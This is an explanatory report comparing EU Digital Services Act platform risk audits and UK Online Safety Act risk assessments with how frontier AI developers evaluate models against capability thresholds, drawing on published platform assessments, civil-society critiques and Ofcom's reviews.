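# Platform risk audits and frontier model evaluations compared

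## Platform audits and frontier model evaluations in outline

A platform risk audit is an outside review of a large online service, such as a social network, marketplace or search engine, against the legal duties of the company running it. A frontier model evaluation tests what an advanced AI model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get it to do despite its safeguards. Both exist because the company behind a product knows far more about its dangers than anyone outside and has reasons to understate them.

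An EU statute requires platform audits and sets their schedule. The UK has a related law without the audit requirement. By contrast, frontier developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, began evaluating their models largely on their own initiative. Outside audits of what they report are only beginning.

### One year under the Digital Services Act

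The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU law on online intermediaries. Much of it applies to services of every size, but its strictest duties apply only to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services as very large online platforms or search engines, and the strictest duties take effect four months after it notifies the company. The list extends beyond social media companies such as Meta, X and TikTok to Booking.com, Zalando, Temu and several pornography sites (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

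The yearly cycle starts with the company's own work. Under Article 34, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, a very large platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. Every assessment has to cover four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
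- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

For each group, the company considers how severe and how probable the harm is, and how its own systems contribute. Those systems include the recommender (the software that picks what each user sees next), content moderation, advertising and data handling. The company must also look at deliberate manipulation, such as through fake accounts, and at differences between regions and languages. It must carry out an assessment at least once a year, and another before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that Meta prepared one of these pre-launch assessments when it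 planned to move from professional fact-checking to notes written by users.

Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The law lists many options, including redesigning a feature, adjusting the recommender, speeding up moderation, checking users' ages and labelling deepfakes. Companies must also weigh how a measure affects fundamental rights, since deleting too much lawful speech is itself harmful. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds no indication in the law that a company must mitigate every risk it has identified; the company has wide discretion over which risks to address and how, under the Commission's supervision.

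The platform must also undergo an independent audit under Article 37 at least once a year, at its own expense. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The audit covers all the due-diligence duties in the DSA's third chapter, such as those on transparency reports and advertising archives as well as those on risk, and any commitments the company has made under the EU's codes of conduct. The auditor's opinion on compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must add recommendations and a timeframe for carrying them out. An auditor who could not examine something, or could not reach an opinion on it, must explain why.

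An audit covers a set period in the past. The audit report published by X (2025), for example, covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025.

If the audit opinion is not positive, the company must respond formally by adopting an audit implementation report within one month of receiving the recommendations. It can refuse a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and set out any other steps it has taken to deal with the breach.

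Publication comes last, under Article 42. As soon as its reports are complete, the company sends them to the European Commission and to the national regulator in the country where it is established. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it must publish the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit report and its response to the audit. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages, though the Commission expects it to mark each cut and justify it to the regulators. The Commission says publication is meant to let the public compare the platform's account of itself with the auditor's findings.

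That comparison is imperfect because companies must publish their latest risk assessment even when it falls outside the period the auditor examined, so a reader may be comparing this year's assessment with an audit of last year's conduct. The first full round was also slow. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and the duties applied from that August. The first audit reports were due in late August and early September 2024, and the results became public in late November. They ran to thousands of pages, which, in Sullivan's account, hardly anyone outside expert circles read.

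The Commission also enforces the rules itself. It conducts investigations and, as Peers sets out, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The United Kingdom's version, without the yearly audit

The UK's Online Safety Act (OSA) of 2023 also begins with a risk assessment by the company, but it covers far more companies. Sullivan gives an estimate of 100,000 providers in scope, compared with 20 companies with very large services in the EU in early 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises the providers.

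Every service in scope must assess the risk of illegal content. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) divides the task into four steps. First, the provider identifies which risks could arise, using a list of 17 kinds of priority illegal content, such as terrorism, grooming and fraud, and Ofcom's profiles of the features that tend to make each one worse. Second, taking existing safeguards into account, it judges how likely each kind is on its service and how much damage it would do, and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. Third, it adopts safety measures from Ofcom's Codes of Practice or alternatives whose adequacy it must explain in writing. Fourth, it reports the outcome to its senior management, monitors whether the measures work, and keeps the assessment up to date.

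The measures expected of a provider depend on its service's risk level. Recommendations aimed at grooming, for example, apply only to services with a medium or high risk of grooming. A provider that rates its risk too low is therefore expected to take fewer measures.

For the children's risk assessment, a provider first asks whether children are likely to use its service. If they are, section 11 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, which follows the same four steps. This assessment includes material that is lawful for adults. Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the most serious category is pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Bullying, violent content, dangerous stunts and several other kinds of content rank below these.

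The main structural difference from the EU is that the OSA requires no yearly independent audit. Ofcom reviews assessments itself, and most providers need to hand over their records only if Ofcom asks for them. Stricter rules apply to the largest services, which Ofcom listed in a register published on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*). Services in two of the register's three categories must send Ofcom every risk assessment and publish a summary. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* places YouTube, TikTok, Google Search and the search function of ChatGPT among them. Ofcom expected the records by October 2026 and the summaries by November.

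The British system uses outside experts occasionally. When Ofcom suspects a breach or wants to understand a risk, it can commission what the OSA calls a skilled person's report, or tell the provider to commission one from someone Ofcom has approved. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, describe these reports as similar to DSA audits but less regular. In the EU, an opinion on every very large service is published each year, but it comes from an organisation that the service pays. Ofcom can act on what it finds, but it examines only the services it has the time and reason to examine.

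### How frontier developers check their models

An AI developer's safety framework is a policy that states which capabilities or risks would lead the developer to apply which safeguards. Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that trigger stronger safeguards once a model has them.

Suppose a framework sets a threshold at the point where a model could substantially help someone with basic training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. The developer releases models below that threshold with its ordinary safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework commits the developer to adding filters that block requests for such help and tightening security around the model's weights before release. The weights are a file of numbers that a thief could copy to run the model without any filters.

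The developer runs model evaluations to learn whether a model has crossed the threshold. It might ask the model several hundred questions about laboratory methods. It might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the real task. It might also pay specialists to try to get the model to answer requests it normally refuses. The threshold is written in ordinary language but the tests yield scores, so someone, usually working for the developer, has to judge whether the scores amount to "substantial help".

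The results go into a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model. The card also describes the evaluations, the safeguards and the developer's conclusion about its thresholds. Of the documents in the EU cycle, the platform's own risk assessment is the most similar, because a company also writes it about itself.

As with the British risk levels, a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold triggers a set of measures. But Ofcom's levels measure the risk that remains on a service with its existing safeguards in place, while a capability threshold usually concerns what the model could do without safeguards, since the point is to decide which ones it needs. Ofcom also wrote its own scale and recommended measures, whereas developers mostly wrote their own thresholds, though the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice now set some of the terms.

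### Two legal meanings of systemic risk

Both EU laws use the phrase "systemic risk", but with different meanings. Legislators borrowed it from finance, where it has a fairly settled meaning, the risk that one bank's failure brings down others until the whole system is in danger. The DSA does not define the phrase. It lists the four groups of harm above, and the list is open-ended.

The AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, break the definition into three elements. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose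 models. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation.

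The DSA and the AI Act use "systemic risk" to mean different things. A video app whose feed keeps teenagers scrolling through the night poses a systemic risk under the DSA, whose recitals mention behavioural addiction, even if every clip is lawful and the recommender is years old. The AI Act's definition excludes this risk because it has nothing to do with the capabilities of the most advanced AI models. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen poses a systemic risk under the AI Act, even if it has few customers and appears on no platform. The DSA's systemic-risk duties would not cover that model because they apply only to services with at least 45 million users.

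The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific" to the most advanced models. Older models can also provide some help with weapons, so on a strict reading that risk would not count. Hacker and colleagues instead count a risk if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced ones do. They are unhappy with the result, with some reason. Image tools well behind the frontier can produce fake sexual pictures of real people, and this reading excludes that harm because less advanced models cause it too. If the pictures circulate on a very large platform, the DSA applies.

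Palumbo thinks commentators can overstate the contrast. Harm to "society as a whole" is so vague a category that it is close to open-ended, and both laws rest on the same treaty power over the internal market. Where a very large platform has built an AI model into its service, the AI Act presumes that complying with the DSA's risk duties also satisfies the AI Act's, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Recital 110 of the AI Act supports him, since its examples include effects on democratic processes and the dissemination of illegal or false content, both of which the DSA also covers. His argument is persuasive about the interests the two laws protect, but it is less helpful to an auditor, because platform audits examine a service and what its users encounter there, while model evaluations examine a model's abilities.

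### Risk assessment, evaluation and audit

People who write about AI and platforms often use "audit", "risk assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Terzis and colleagues criticize this habit, but they too discuss platforms' assessments of their own risks under the heading of internal audits. Researchers also say they are "auditing" a platform when they open fake accounts and record what the recommender shows them, which is closer to what an AI developer would call an evaluation.

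The pathogen example shows how evaluations, risk assessments and audits differ. An evaluation is a test that produces a result, such as how many more steps novices completed with the model's help than without it. A risk assessment is the company's own written account of what such results mean, given who will use the model and how well the filters work, and it ends with a judgement about the risk. In an audit, an outside body judges the company against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework, whether its judgement follows from the results, and whether the filters were in place on the day of release.

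In an audit, someone independent compares evidence against a standard and reports whether the company has met it. Outside involvement alone does not make something an audit. A specialist firm that spends two weeks attacking a model's safeguards and sends the developer a list of weaknesses has performed an evaluation, which an auditor could then use as evidence. A long and candid system card is still a risk assessment, even if many outside testers contributed to it.

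Frontier developers already produce many evaluations and assessments, but they mostly lack the independent audit that the DSA has required of platforms every year since 2023. A DSA auditor examines a service in daily operation against duties set by a legislature. An auditor of an AI developer would often be checking a promise that the developer wrote itself, and a model's most dangerous abilities may never appear in ordinary use. The question is which parts of platform auditing would still work on an AI developer, and which depend on conditions that only platforms meet.

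## What platforms wrote in their EU risk assessments

An auditor can check a company's risk rating only if its risk assessment explains how the company reached that rating.

The DSA contains no scale for rating how severe or probable a risk is, so each company made its own. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) compares several assessments from the first round. Meta scored 122 risks on Facebook, both without and with its safeguards. Google defined 40 risks across its services but published no table of scores. TikTok kept close to the wording of the law and scored only the risk remaining after its safeguards. X published its scoring tables in full, which makes its method the easiest to follow.

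### How X scored gender-based violence

X (2023) describes a four-phase risk assessment process. Staff first divided Article 34 of the DSA into individual risks and grouped them into 15 assessments, on subjects such as terrorist content, freedom of expression and gender-based violence.

They then rated the inherent risk of each, which is the risk if X had no safeguards. X scores probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Probability runs from "very unlikely", for something that may happen once a year, to "almost certain", for something that happens daily. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how reversible it is, with gravity counting most. The result falls into one of five bands: 1 to 4 is negligible, 5 to 9 low, 10 to 14 medium, 15 to 19 high and 20 to 25 critical. X moves very severe but improbable events up to "high", because a catastrophe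 that may happen once a year would otherwise score 5, which is "low".

In the third phase, X rates its safeguards from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Finally, it converts the inherent-risk band into a number from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical) and multiplies that by the safeguard score. The product is the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. X sorts it into the same five bands.

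X (2025) applied this method to gender-based violence, in which it includes sexual harassment, threats and the sharing of intimate images without consent. X had revised its method in 2024, but it still multiplied the same two scores, and the 2023 numbers give the same ratings here. It rated the risk "likely" (4), citing how often it had enforced the relevant rules, though the published version leaves that number blank. It rated the severity "high" (4). It considered the harm very grave and often irreversible but its reach only low to moderate, partly because few users had reported non-consensual nudity. Multiplying the two scores gives 16, a high inherent risk, which converts to 4.

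X then listed its safeguards, including its rules, training for moderators, tools for blocking other users, and a new technical link to StopNCII, a service that works to stop intimate images from being shared without consent. X rated these safeguards "defined" (3), which gave a residual risk of 12, or medium. The table shows the residual risk that each of the other four safeguard ratings would have given.

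| Rating of the safeguards | Score | Inherent risk × safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 4 × 5 = 20 | Critical |
| Ad hoc | 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | High |
| Defined (X's choice) | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Medium |
| Managed | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Low |
| Optimised | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Negligible |

The abuse is the same in every row, and the risk falls from high to low as the safeguards go from "ad hoc" to "managed". X defines ad hoc safeguards as lacking standard processes, defined ones as documented and repeatable, and managed ones as also having a set process for acting on feedback. These definitions mostly describe how well X organises its work. None sets a figure for results, such as the share of abusive images that X removes before anyone reports them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the 3 should have been a 2 or a 4.

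Oddly, the risk in this example also comes out higher on the scale with weak safeguards ("critical") than with none ("high"). If X gives its safeguards the best score, no risk can end above "low", however bad it was at the start.

Ratings of inherent risk are hardly more reliable. Google, which also rates risks before accounting for safeguards, called that step "necessarily theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", because its services have long had safeguards and it has to imagine the services without them.

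X gave one reason for its rating of 3. It wrote that many of the safeguards might count as "managed", but that it had "no proactive enforcement" for non-consensual nudity. X (2024) gave the same rating a year earlier and explained it in the same words, so X had known of this gap for at least a year. Its plans for the following year included better automated detection in general, but the only specific measures still legible for this group of risks concerned suicide and self-harm.

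X also noted in 2025 that generative AI could make such abuse more likely. The European Commission has since opened an investigation into X over Grok, the AI chatbot built into the service. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, the risks, including manipulated sexually explicit images, "seem to have materialised". The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed how Grok would affect several risks, including gender-based violence, and whether it carried out the required pre-launch assessment. The investigation does not establish that X broke the rules, but it shows how quickly a new feature can make a yearly score out of date. X's "medium" score described the service as it stood around 30 June 2025.

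### Design and data in the first round

Other companies' first assessments had comparable gaps. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) covers the 19 services that published assessments in late 2024. The institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the companies with reporting for the first time on how their services may contribute to systemic risks. It mainly criticises many of them for writing about what users post and neglecting how product design adds to the harm.

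Snap wrote seven pages on physical and mental well-being without considering its disappearing messages, its map of users' locations, or Quick Add, a feature that recommended adults to minors as contacts. Bernard found the same pattern at Meta, which defined nearly all its risks as users violating its rules. Excessive use, lost sleep and beauty filters don't break those rules, so they barely appeared. A company that starts from its existing rules will mostly find problems it is already working on. Google did better, since almost half of the 40 risks it listed concerned the design and functioning of its services.

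The institute's other criticism, about data and metrics, also applies to Google. YouTube discussed whether its design could be addictive for children and pointed to its screen-time tools, but did not report whether those tools reduce the risk. TikTok likewise pointed to its daily time limit without reporting whether it reduces the risk. Documents from US lawsuits show that TikTok's internal teams expected time-management tools to have little effect.

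The Knight-Georgetown Institute's later report *Measuring Risk* compares the EU assessments by Snap, YouTube, Meta and TikTok with court documents. At Snap and YouTube, the institute found detailed internal data on user behaviour and the means to test whether a safeguard works, but their EU assessments mostly described policies and features. For Meta and TikTok, it found significant gaps between the safeguards they described to the EU and how well those safeguards worked according to internal documents. Plaintiffs select the most damaging documents, but these still show that the companies had measurements they could have reported. That makes it harder to attribute the missing measurements to inexperience, even though nobody had agreed on how to measure such things.

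### ECNL's five lessons from three rounds

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, followed five platforms through the rounds of 2023, 2024 and 2025: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It looked mainly at fundamental rights, so its results say less about, for example, counterfeit goods. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* asks for the following:

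1. Companies should assess each risk specifically instead of making general declarations.
2. They should examine effects on fundamental rights as diligently as other risks, including the effects of their own safeguards.
3. They should support their claims with relevant data.
4. They should explain whom they consulted, what those people said and what changed as a result.
5. They should take account of the EU's different languages and countries.

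TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "medium" in 2025. It listed the five rights it considered most relevant but did not say how badly or how often its service affected each one. X published the numerical cut-offs for its priority tiers in 2023, so ECNL's criticism that it discloses no thresholds is not quite fair. Outsiders still lack the evidence behind the scores that determine the tiers.

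A filter that removes more illegal content will usually remove more lawful speech too. Meta acknowledged for both Facebook and Instagram that its moderation "can" lead to over-enforcement, but did not report how often this had happened during the year. None of the five companies covered the full range of rights in the EU Charter, and ECNL found no serious treatment of privacy, although all five depend on personal data. The companies could argue that the task is ill-defined. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) also describes the method for assessing effects on rights as underspecified, and proposes a decision tree that records the right affected, the interference and its justification.

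Most of ECNL's examples of poor data lack a necessary comparison. TikTok counted the illegal content it had removed proactively but gave no estimate of how much it had missed or removed by mistake. X reported that users appealed about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels and won about 1% of those appeals, and concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. This conclusion assumes that every user who did not appeal agreed with the label.

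Appeal figures can make moderation look more or less accurate than it is. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about moderation and reversed 247,357 decisions, or 51%. TikTok reinstated about 43% of the content that users complained about, while reporting over 98% accuracy for its automated moderation. These figures can be consistent, although ECNL sees a conflict between them. People tend to appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so a system could be right 98% of the time and still have half of its appealed decisions reversed. X overturned 363 of 1,952 appealed decisions on illegal content over six months, nearly 19%, but its risk assessment used the more flattering figure of 0.18% of decisions overturned. ECNL is right that neither YouTube nor TikTok discussed in its assessment why so many appeals succeed.

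The assessments were similarly thin on consultation. X named a few civil society organisations but dealt mostly with governments and law enforcement. Facebook listed the subjects on which it had sought views, but left out what people told it. X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. TikTok had earlier addressed national differences only through two case studies, on France and Spain.

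ECNL found that most first-round reports had no section on fundamental rights, and that by the third round only YouTube's still lacked one. The later reports were also better organised and easier to read, but ECNL found no meaningful improvement in their content.

### Recurring risks and the guidelines on minors

Some of the learning was supposed to come from regulators. Article 35(2) of the DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the Commission. The report must cover the most prominent and recurrent risks and best practices for reducing them.

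The Board adopted its first report on 18 November 2025. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes it as a recap of what companies and outside groups had already written. The recurring risks included sexual exploitation of children, covert interference around elections, abuse that silences people, unsafe or counterfeit goods, and recommender systems that promote harmful posts because those posts hold attention. The Board concluded that AI moderation could be both a safeguard and a risk. It relied heavily on information from the companies, and expected researchers' access to platform data to improve later editions.

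This first edition did not identify best practices. Poland's regulator described it as containing "effective measures" in UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), but the Board had not judged them. In its second report, published in July 2026, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) again declined to call any measure "best" or even "good", and added that companies should not read the report as guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35. A company could therefore learn that others have screen-time tools, but not whether its own was adequate.

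The Commission was more definite about children. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28, a separate DSA duty, and it uses them as a benchmark for enforcement. According to EU Reporter, the Commission tells platforms in the guidelines not to rely on users' own statements of their age, to set children's accounts to the highest level of protection by default, and not to suggest adults to children as contacts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute had found that Snap's first assessment omitted this last problem.

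The effect was visible in the next round of reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the guidelines, which they had not done in 2025. Snapchat added two risks, children under 13 getting onto the service and criminals recruiting minors. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. These are the companies' own descriptions. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that users would move to less safe sites and that checks would endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor rejected the argument, but the two were at least disagreeing about a specific measure.

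Generative AI, which most companies had rated as an emerging threat in 2025, appeared throughout the 2026 reports. Google added risks about people discussing suicide with AI and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress wrote that fake reviews had become harder to detect. X accepted that AI features make fake intimate images easier to produce but, despite the Grok investigation, mostly treated this as a problem with content made elsewhere. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear how many AI-generated videos TikTok had failed to label, and ECNL had found the same gap in its removal figures.

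### The defence that companies were still learning

The early rounds can reasonably be defended, because no company had ever assessed its effect on "civic discourse" for a regulator and the Commission had not explained what it wanted. On this view, the first reports were meant to be imperfect, and publishing them would let regulators, researchers and companies compare them and work out what a good one looks like. CERRE's *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management under the DSA* welcomed the first reports in this spirit, and X called its 2023 assessment a "blueprint" for later years. AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) saw advantages in "learning together" but pointed out that outside researchers have far less information than the other parties, and that nobody had explained how the learning would work.

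If the defence is right, later rounds should contain better evidence as well as better headings. ECNL's review of three rounds counts against the defence. *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (What To Fix, 2026) also counts against it, finding that the third round still did not adequately cover the risks of platform services that let users earn money, even though companies had launched or closed several of these services during the year.

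X reported lower residual risk in five areas in 2024, and in 2025 it lowered the rating for elections and civic discourse again. Both times it credited better safeguards and a "more refined evaluation" of the risks. Readers cannot tell how much each contributed, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change in how X measured risk.

The guidelines on minors are the best evidence for the defence, but they support a modified version of it. Companies changed what they wrote after the Commission told them what to compare themselves with. Where it gave no such benchmark, three years of publication and criticism achieved much less. One round of reports is limited evidence, and outsiders have not yet read all the 2026 reports, which may contain better outcome data.

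Companies also have a reason to hold back that experience will not remove, because a candid report can become evidence against them. The Commission based its investigation of Snapchat partly on the company's own assessments from 2023 to 2025. An analysis in Lawfare calls the assessments defensive and gives the example of Wikipedia, which considers being blocked by a whole country its biggest risk but left it out because it did not regard it as an EU systemic risk. X added a notice to its 2025 assessment that nobody should use the results for other regulatory or litigation purposes. More guidance can clarify which figures such companies should publish, but it will not make them volunteer other information.

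### The same questions for an AI developer

A frontier developer's risk report starts from capability thresholds instead of a list of harms, but ECNL's lessons can also be turned into questions about that report. The earlier example of a model that might help a novice make a pathogen shows how.

The developer has an advantage on the first question because its threshold already names a specific route to harm. It can also measure the risk before safeguards by testing its model with the filters switched off, whereas Google had to imagine YouTube without safeguards. The developer's judgement about "substantial help" can still be vague. It has the same role as the 3 that X gave its safeguards, and is just as hard to check if the reasons aren't stated.

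A developer can miss fundamental rights more easily than a platform can. If the developer's framework has thresholds only for weapons and cyberattacks, the developer can follow it exactly and never assess privacy or discrimination.

The developer's tests produce numbers, but a count of blocked requests would have the same flaw as TikTok's count of removals, because it doesn't show how many dangerous requests got through. A developer can estimate that figure by having testers attack the filters and reporting how often the attacks succeed, although paid testers may not behave like real attackers.

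The question about consultation also needs adapting. Biologists and security specialists can judge whether a test is realistic, but they cannot speak for the people who would bear the risk. The report should explain what these specialists objected to and what the developer changed. Languages matter for a narrower reason than on a social network. A pathogen is equally dangerous wherever someone makes it, but a filter tested mainly in English may allow a request in Maltese that it would block in English.

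X's method of multiplying scores would work poorly for a frontier developer, because the worst outcomes in its report are improbable and extremely severe. X had to override its calculated scores for risks with that combination.

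## What Ofcom found when it reviewed risk assessments itself

Companies covered by the UK's OSA had more guidance than X or Meta had in the EU. Ofcom wrote the method, the list of harms and the rating scale before the first assessments were due. It then read a sample of those assessments itself and found many of the faults critics had found in the EU reports.

### What a provider must put in writing

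The OSA requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment but sets no score or checklist for meeting that standard. In practice, a provider has to show that it considered the matters the OSA lists, such as its users, features and business model, and that it had evidence for its conclusions.

In the first of Ofcom's four steps, the provider uses Ofcom's Risk Profiles. It answers a questionnaire about its service, and the answers produce a list of risk factors. An encrypted messaging app, for example, has to consider how encryption could help people who groom children, even if no user has ever reported a case. The provider then adds anything about its own service that the profiles miss.

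According to Ofcom's *Record-Keeping and Review Guidance* (2026), the written record of an illegal content assessment should include:

- who completed the assessment, who is responsible for it and who approved it;
- the risk factors from the profiles that apply to the service;
- a rating of high, medium, low or negligible for each of 18 kinds of priority illegal content (17 until June 2026), with the evidence and reasoning behind it;
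- any existing safeguards the provider took into account, what risk each one is meant to reduce, how it does so, and how it affected the rating;
- how the provider will keep the assessment up to date.

The record of a children's assessment should also cover recommender systems, functions that let adults find or contact children, and features that affect how much time children spend on the service.

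The item on safeguards is stricter than X's method in the EU, which gave a group of safeguards a single score. Under Ofcom's guidance, a provider should explain what its safeguards do and how they changed the rating, so a reader can see which ones the rating depends on.

Ofcom considers this guidance when it decides whether a provider has kept proper records. The maximum fine for failing to keep them is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

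### Demanding records and calling in a skilled person

Ofcom obtains the records through formal information requests, which companies must by law answer accurately, completely and on time. If the answer leaves doubts, Ofcom can turn to a skilled person, the outside expert mentioned earlier. Under section 104 of the OSA, in *Part 7 OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* (2024), it can use this power to look into a suspected breach. It can also use it to understand a risk, but only if it considers that the provider may be at risk of breaking the rules.

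Ofcom therefore cannot routinely order a report on every large service each year, the way the DSA requires annual audits. It needs a reason to examine the particular company. The only time Ofcom must obtain a report is before it orders a provider to use a particular technology against terrorist or child abuse content.

### The first year's 104 records

Ofcom opened a programme to monitor illegal content assessments in March 2025 and requested records from large and small services. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), published that December, covers 104 records. Resolver's *What Ofcom's Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, a software vendor's account of a talk by an Ofcom speaker, divides them into 72 on illegal content and 32 on children. The records totalled more than 10,000 pages.

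Ofcom found "notable issues" and set out five areas for improvement: covering every kind of harmful content, analysing features, showing that safeguards work, using relevant evidence, and governance.

Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that in 69 of the 104 records, the provider had not named the person responsible for the assessment. Many records lacked any plan for keeping the assessment current, according to Katten's *New year, new risk assessment*.

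Unsupported "low" ratings matter more. Slaughter and May report that providers often lacked evidence for the risk levels they chose, especially low ones. A provider might cite the small number of grooming reports it receives. That could mean there is little grooming on its service, or that children do not recognise it or cannot find the reporting button. A mistaken "low" also saves the provider the cost of extra safety measures. The first lesson in *What can we learn*, a summary by another law firm, Wiggin, is that providers must explain "low" and "negligible" ratings robustly and support them with evidence.

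Low ratings often rested on safeguards that providers assumed were working. Providers described their moderation and the changes they had made to their recommenders, but explained poorly how they knew these worked. The reasoning can become circular. A company assumes that its filter catches most illegal material, rates the remaining risk as low on that basis, and then sees no need to test the filter. Resolver writes that in the second year, providers should show how each safeguard reduces a specific harm, how they monitor its effect, and how they use the results in the next assessment.

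Many providers also failed to identify the risks of particular features, such as encrypted messaging, although Ofcom's questionnaire is designed to identify them. The Commission's guidelines on minors changed what EU platforms wrote, but the British records suggest that a benchmark is not enough on its own, at least in the first round.

Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns about their assessments, and asked five to reconsider their risk levels. All 11 sent revised versions or further information.

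### The charge that Ofcom failed to act

The Molly Rose Foundation is a suicide prevention charity named after Molly Russell, who died at 14 after seeing large amounts of self-harm and suicide content online. Its *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) accuses platforms of systematically understating their risks and Ofcom of letting them.

Ofcom's main evidence is the ratings platforms gave themselves. No platform rated itself high-risk for children seeing content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, and in most of the 34 children's assessments Ofcom counts, platforms rated their risk for suicide and self-harm material as low. In only one of 69 illegal content assessments did a platform rate its risk for the offence of encouraging or assisting suicide as high. (These totals differ slightly from Resolver's.) One major platform rated itself low-risk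 for every harm it examined.

The foundation compares these ratings with two pieces of research. In its own test, more than 95% of the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to a 15-year-old's account contained harmful suicide, self-harm or intense depression content. One account cannot show what most teenagers see. The second piece of research is better evidence. It found that across six of the largest sites, more than a third of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had come across suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content in the previous week. The figure does not show which of the six sites rated its risk wrongly, but it would be hard to explain if none of them were high-risk.

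The foundation argues that because Ofcom asked only five platforms to reconsider their ratings, it "tacitly endorsed" the rest. Ofcom has not said that it agrees with those ratings, and a regulator may leave a rating alone because it has other priorities. The practical effect is still much the same, because a provider can keep applying the measures for a low-risk service until Ofcom objects.

The charge that Ofcom ignored "clear-cut" breaches overstates the evidence. Ofcom had written of "outstanding concerns" about several assessments, which is not a legal finding. To establish a breach, it has to investigate, issue a provisional notice and consider the company's reply. The missing names are different because anyone can check whether a name is in the record.

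Ofcom's case for negotiating rests mainly on Snapchat. *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025) explains that Ofcom doubted whether Snap's assessment was suitable and sufficient, but offered the company "compliance remediation", a short period in which a provider can put things right without a formal investigation. Snap submitted a revised assessment on 1 December 2025, nine months after the programme began. Ofcom found "significant and meaningful change" and took no further action. It later added that the revised ratings oblige Snapchat to adopt a broad range of safety measures.

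Ofcom achieved this without a court case. But it did not say which ratings had changed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new ones are right.

Ofcom has also answered the wider complaint that it is slow. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that the regulator first had to write codes to have something to measure a company's response against. He described early talks, compliance work and fines as a "continuum of enforcement". The argument about codes is reasonable for complicated safety measures but weaker for the missing names, since Ofcom had published its guidance on records in December 2024.

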